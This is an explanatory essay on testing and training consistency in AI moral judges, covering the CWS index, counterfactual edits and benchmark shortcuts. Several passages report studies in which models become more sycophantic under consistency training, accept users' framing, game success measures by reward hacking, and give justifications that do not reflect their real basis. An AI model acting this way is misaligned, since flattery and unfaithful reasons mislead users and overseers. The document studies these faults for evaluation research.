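Training more than halved the flips caused by reordering. It barely affected how often the model sided with both narrators, and the model did slightly worse on the fables. The trained model hedged less and used words such as "must" and "should" more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reach a verdict, and that the easiest way to do so is to accept whatever the user assumes.

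The four examples made the model even steadier and greatly reduced how often it sided with both narrators. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. A tester who measured only flips, or only flips and perspective swaps, would have thought this version was the best.

After the training, the model was less consistent at comparing pairs of arguments, flipping on 38.5% of them, up from 29.9%. Its accuracy was about the same on pairs where it made a stable pick both before and after training. A model can thus become more consistent in its moral verdicts while becoming less consistent in judging arguments, so a developer can't assume that an improvement on one test will carry over to another.

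This experiment rewarded argument quality, so it tests training for consistency only indirectly. It also used one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once, though all three versions showed the same overall pattern. The drop on the fables was about three percentage points, and each fable had only one accepted moral. The evidence that judgment got worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve along with consistency.

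In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models specific faults, then trained them for consistency itself. The consistency training reduced reward hacking, where a model games the measure of its success, and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. But it made sycophancy worse. They conclude that the effect depends on which behaviours are already stable under the changes used in training. This fits the majority rule above. If a model flatters the user in most rewordings of a question, the easiest way to become consistent is to flatter the user in all of them.

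### The case for training on consistency

There are still good reasons to train models for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers normally train a model on each answer separately. This misses faults that show up only when someone compares two answers, such as siding with whoever tells the story. A reward that depends on both answers can penalise the contradiction directly.

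Such a reward is also easier to provide than a reward for the right answer. Philosophers disagree about whether insects are conscious, but they can agree that two wordings of that question deserve the same answer. Models can write the rewordings and check the replies, so the training can cover far more questions than experts could rate. Oesterheld hopes that a model trained this way would learn to think through philosophical issues more carefully, and so get better at philosophy in general.

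Oesterheld's GPT-5 Nano results give a rough idea of how much a developer could gain. The most consistent of 116 prompts should be about 2.5 standard deviations more consistent than average. With a correlation of 0.24, it should be about 0.6 standard deviations better at rating arguments, ahead of roughly 73% of the prompts. That is worthwhile for a method that needs no expert ratings. For Claude Haiku 3, the same calculation gives almost no gain. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues at the extremes. Heavy training may push a model well beyond anything in his sample, where it could become consistent in ways that have nothing to do with judging well.

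One such way is to give bland answers that never commit to anything. Pres and colleagues accept that this could happen and recommend combining consistency with other goals. If L measures how well the model does on ordinary training, such as matching good answers or pleasing human raters, and C measures how consistent its answers are, the developer would maximise

$$L + \lambda C,$$

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The first term should stop the model from becoming vague or repeating one verdict for every dispute. But it will correct a bias only if the ordinary training data does. Human raters often like replies that take their side, so rewarding the model for pleasing them could reinforce the very habit that consistency training is supposed to remove.

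The choice of framings matters at least as much as λ. Rewarding a model for giving the same verdict when only the wording of the tenant's story changes would leave a bias towards the narrator intact, and could strengthen it. The training would target that bias directly if it rewarded the model for blaming the same person when the landlord tells the story, though the model could still settle on the wrong person. Even if the model's judgment didn't improve, this would have some value because the tenant and the landlord would hear the same verdict.

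Pres and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they consider it an open question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model rigid. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and checking for new faults afterward. Developers could also keep some questions with known answers out of the training and stop training if accuracy on them starts to fall. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the fables in much the same way, and without them the training would have looked more successful than it was.

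## Testing that a judge also notices what matters

A judge who gives the same verdict on every dispute never flips, so a tester who rewards steadiness also has to check that verdicts change when they should. Discrimination here means giving different verdicts to cases that differ in something that matters, not prejudice. In the deposit dispute, a sound judge ignores the order of the options but reconsiders on learning that the stain was there before the tenant moved in.

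### Edits that should change the verdict

The most direct test is to change one reason in a case and leave everything else alone.

| Case | Edit | Who should come off better |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord keeps a deposit because of a stained carpet | The stain was there when the tenant moved in | The tenant |
| A man reads his sister's diary | She had told him that he could | The man |
| A woman who promised to help a friend move goes to a concert instead | Remove the promise | The woman |

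The tester gives the judge both versions many times, in separate conversations, and compares how often the judge reaches each verdict on each version. Shifts in the expected direction raise the judge's score, and shifts in the opposite direction lower it. A judge that never changes its verdict scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores zero on average.

A model could pass by reacting to a single word. If it has learned that people with "permission" are usually in the right, it will excuse the brother without understanding why permission matters. The tester can check for this with a control such as "He asked for her permission, and she refused", which contains the word but shouldn't help him. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research summary from MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes a 2022 study of whether models know when to break a rule. The models relied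 heavily on literal rules and particular keywords rather than on the rules' purposes.

A verdict can also rightly stay the same after a relevant edit. If the landlord made up the stain, it hardly matters that the carpet was new. It therefore helps to choose fairly close cases, or to ask for a rating, which can change even when the verdict doesn't.

Deleting a fact is another useful edit. Without the carpet's age, a good judge might ask for it or give a conditional verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that only three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

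### What people have to agree on

Making these edits requires less agreement than writing an answer key. People who disagree about whether the landlord was fair can still agree that proof of an older stain would weaken his case. Fluri and colleagues' bail test worked the same way, since nobody had to know which suspects deserved bail to see that a worse criminal record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances.

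But people do have to agree that the fact matters and which side it favours. If the tester expects the verdict to reverse, people also have to agree that the fact is weighty enough to reverse it. These are all moral judgments. A reframing test needs human judgment too, but it is much easier to agree that the order of the options is irrelevant than to agree on everything that is relevant.

For example, MINT Lab describes a 2024 study by Fränken and colleagues, who generated dilemmas with controlled features, such as whether a harm was a means to a good end or a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, rated a harm less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will count this as good discrimination, while someone who rejects it will say the models responded to something irrelevant. Moral particularists raise a more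 general difficulty, because they think a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Even "a promise is a reason to do what you promised" may then fail if someone obtained the promise by threats.

Before testing any model, the tester can ask a varied group of people which way each edit should move the verdict, and keep only the edits on which nearly everyone agrees. This makes failures more convincing, but it limits the test to uncontroversial reasons, so a judge could pass and still give strange weight to the reasons people argue about.

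Some evidence suggests that models respond to the wrong things. MINT Lab reports that *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time and kept to such preferences even when the prompt described bad consequences. Yet leading models gave consistent answers only 60–80% of the time when the researchers phrased the same dilemma differently. This is roughly the opposite of what a sound judge would do, though ignoring the consequences is a fault only if they were serious enough to matter.

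Short test cases may also make a judge look better at noticing what matters than it is, because almost every fact in them is relevant. In a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, models generally did better than non-expert people at tasks such as identifying the relevant features of standard ethical vignettes. When the researchers buried those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. A tester should therefore try some of the edits inside long, messy accounts like the ones people write.

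### Consistency and discrimination in experts

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts. In 1974, Hillel Einhorn proposed necessary conditions for expert judgment. For instance, experts should judge the same case the same way on different occasions, and experts in the same field should broadly agree. Meeting such conditions doesn't prove expertise, since a whole profession can agree on a mistake.

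*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) credits Einhorn, and later David Weiss and James Shanteau, with the idea that good judges should at least be consistent and discriminating. It describes a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for a repeated case differed by more than 20 percentage points 13% of the time.

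Weiss and Shanteau combined the two properties in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, which is also named after the statistician William Cochran. It divides discrimination by inconsistency. If a judge rates k cases n times each, x_ij is the j-th rating of case i, x̄_i is the average for case i and x̄ is the average of all the ratings, then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\dfrac{n}{k-1}\displaystyle\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{k(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}.$$

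The top measures how much the judge's ratings differ between cases, and the bottom measures how much its ratings of the same case vary. Suppose three judges rate the strength of four arguments about the deposit from 0 to 10, once in each of two wordings.

| Argument | Constant judge | Random judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 20 words | 5, 5 | 2, 7 | 9, 8 |
| Fairly good, 60 words | 5, 5 | 9, 4 | 6, 7 |
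| Weak, 100 words | 5, 5 | 5, 8 | 4, 3 |
| Very weak, 140 words | 5, 5 | 6, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Discrimination** | 0 | 4.5 | 19.3 |
| **Inconsistency** | 0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| **CWS** | undefined (0/0) | 0.4 | 38.7 |

The discerning judge's averages are 8.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5, around an overall average of 5, so its discrimination is 2 × (3.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 3.5²)/3 ≈ 19.3. Each rating is 0.5 from the average for its argument, so the inconsistency is 8 × 0.5²/4 = 0.5. With many cases, a judge who rates at random scores about 1. The constant judge has no score, but its discrimination of zero shows that it doesn't distinguish between arguments. Oesterheld divides by the variance of a model's ratings, which also guards against a model appearing consistent because it rates everything the same.

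### A judge who counts words

A judge that rates arguments by length alone might give the strong, short argument 1 and 2, the second 4 and 3, the third 6 and 7, and the very weak, long one 9 and 8. These are the discerning judge's ratings in reverse order, so the CWS is again 38.7, although this judge prefers the worst argument. A judge scores well on the index by reliably telling cases apart, whatever it uses to do so.

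Better rewordings would expose this judge. Suppose the second wording pads the short arguments and trims the long ones, without changing their content, until the order of the lengths is reversed. The judge's ratings of the four arguments under the two wordings become 1 and 9, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, and 9 and 1. Each argument's ratings now average 5, so discrimination and the CWS both fall to zero, while a discerning judge's ratings would barely change. But the tester first has to suspect that length affects the ratings, and there may be other irrelevant features that nobody thinks to vary.

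The evidence that these measures identify good human judges is mixed. Mellers and colleagues mention a study of experienced golfers in which a combined measure of consistency and discrimination correlated strongly with putting accuracy. They also tested superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of people in a large forecasting tournament. Participants assigned numbers to phrases such as "likely" in statements about world events. Consistent people gave a phrase similar numbers whatever the event, and discriminating people gave "almost certain" and "almost impossible" very different numbers. Superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on both measures. They also tend to be more intelligent and motivated than the average forecaster, which may explain all of these results.

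On the other hand, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly in their first study, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. The geography students could presumably tell a storm from a clear sky and rate each consistently without knowing how dangerous either is for an aircraft.

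### Rules that ignore the question

Real benchmarks can reward such rules by accident. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested in *JudgeSense* whether AI judges keep their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. They withdrew their first version because the right answer came first in every comparison between two texts. A judge that always answered "A" would therefore have looked perfectly accurate and consistent, and most models did get perfect consistency scores on these comparisons.

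The new version has 880 items from collections that people had already labelled, and it shows each pair of texts in both orders. The researchers then checked how often simple rules would pick the right answer.

| Rule | Which passage is more relevant? | Which response is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "A" | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pick the longer text | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Pick the text that shares more words with the query | 54.0% | not reported |

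None of the rules is clearly better than guessing, since the 95% interval for the last one runs from 47.8% to 60.0%. People had preferred the longer response in about 70% of the original comparisons, so the researchers chose equal numbers of items in which the longer and the shorter response had won. The length rule fails only because of this balancing.

Removing one shortcut from a benchmark can create another. At one stage, Bellibatlu and colleagues chose wrong passages that shared as many words as possible with the query, so that a judge couldn't find the right passage by counting shared words. But a judge could then find it by picking the one with *fewer* shared words. In another draft of the benchmark, the combination of wordings used for an item gave away the right answer. The researchers recommend that anyone who builds a benchmark first report what a judge with no understanding would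 score on it.

They also measured how varied each judge's answers were. On a question with two options, a judge that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits its answers evenly has 1 bit. The lowest entropy for any of the 25 models on any task was 0.88 bits, about that of a 70/30 split, so none was close to a constant judge. But this check can't catch the length rule, because that rule picks "A" about half the time. The rule would also pass the rewording test perfectly, since new instructions don't change the length of the texts. Only comparing its answers with the human labels would reveal that it is no better than guessing.

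For moral disputes without such labels, a tester can work out the verdict that follows from each simple rule, such as favoring the longer argument, and see how often the judge reaches the same one. High agreement doesn't prove that the judge is using the rule, since longer arguments are sometimes better, but it shows which features to edit next.

The answer scale also affects how consistent a judge appears. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the instructions reduced their agreement by 18 percentage points beyond noise. When the researchers merged the same ratings into "high" and "low", the drop was only 7 points, even though the judges were no steadier. The merged scale simply recorded fewer distinctions. A tester who wants to measure both consistency and whether a judge notices what matters should therefore avoid very coarse scales.

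### A few cases with agreed answers

Most moral disputes have no established answer to check a judge against, but some cases are clear enough to provide one. If dated photographs show that the stain was there before the tenant moved in, and the landlord knew it, he shouldn't keep the $1,200. A judge that always sides with landlords will get this case wrong, even if its verdicts are consistent.

The test needs cases where a plausible bad rule gives the wrong answer. The judge who always follows the contract, for example, will fail only on cases where the contract is unfair. Even well-chosen cases can miss many of a judge's errors. A judge that is wrong on 10% of clear cases has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of getting 20 random ones right.

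Passing also shows little about disputed cases, since the test uses cases the tester chose for being easy. The model may also have seen similar cases in training. Polling people about the harder cases doesn't fully solve the problem. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining people's judgments give different answers, and that the combined judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose three readers agree that the landlord may keep the money only if the tenant caused the stain and the carpet still had some value.

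| | Did the tenant cause the stain? | Did the carpet have any value? | May the landlord keep the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reader 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reader 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each reader is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. An answer key made from these votes would mark a consistent judge wrong on at least one question.

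### Judges with different faults

A second judge can reveal an error that the first one repeats under every framing. If two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and the tester knows which case to examine. This works best if the judges have different faults, and Tan and colleagues found that some consistent errors are specific to one model.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli of nine leading AI judges from seven model families. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula shows why adding more of them wouldn't help much. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

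$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth less than 2.3.

Human panels have a similar problem. Experts' judgments are often highly correlated, so an extra expert may add little. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* analyses this correlation. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' estimates with what happened and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel performed. A tester could seek more independent judgments by combining models from different companies with people from different backgrounds. But if all these judges share a prejudice against tenants, they will agree on an unfair verdict.

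### The reasons a judge gives

Reading a judge's reasons can reveal a bad rule that isn't apparent from the verdicts. If a judge defends an outrageous forfeiture by saying only that the lease allows it, the tenant can see what the judge has left out. Examining reasons also helps in disputed cases, because people who disagree about the verdict may agree that a reason is irrelevant or that an argument doesn't follow.

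But the stated reason may not be the one that produced the verdict. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study of more than 50 models in which the models appealed more to duties when reasoning before a verdict and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. A tester can partly check this by editing the case. If the judge says it sided with the tenant because the carpet was old, the tester can make the carpet new. If neither the verdict nor a rating changes, the carpet's age probably mattered less than the judge claimed.

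Even sincere reasons can be bad. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that experience makes people experts only if it gives them immediate, accurate feedback. Nobody can give a judge such feedback on disputed moral cases, so a judge may learn to defend its verdicts well without learning to reach better ones. The people grading its reasons may also reward eloquence or share the judge's mistakes.

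Snoswell and colleagues argue that testers should mostly stop looking for moral ground truth and ask whether a model is reasonable, which is what people in a diverse society ask of each other. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so a model shouldn't lose marks just for differing from the majority. On their account, a reasonable judge

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
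- can justify them with adequate reasons,
- is consistent across morally similar situations, and
- makes reasonable mistakes.

Users could then predict how such a judge would respond to different reasons and guard against its likely errors. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with some reference answer, 28 examined consistency, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

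This seems a better standard for moral advice than consistency or agreement with a crowd. Requiring an acceptable range rules out Hare's fanatic, whom consistency alone allows. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and a whole society can get that wrong. Imprisonment for debt was legal and common in eighteenth-century England, so a panel from that time might have found the fanatical creditor reasonable. Two reasonable judges can also give the tenant and the landlord opposite verdicts, and the standard doesn't determine which judge is right.
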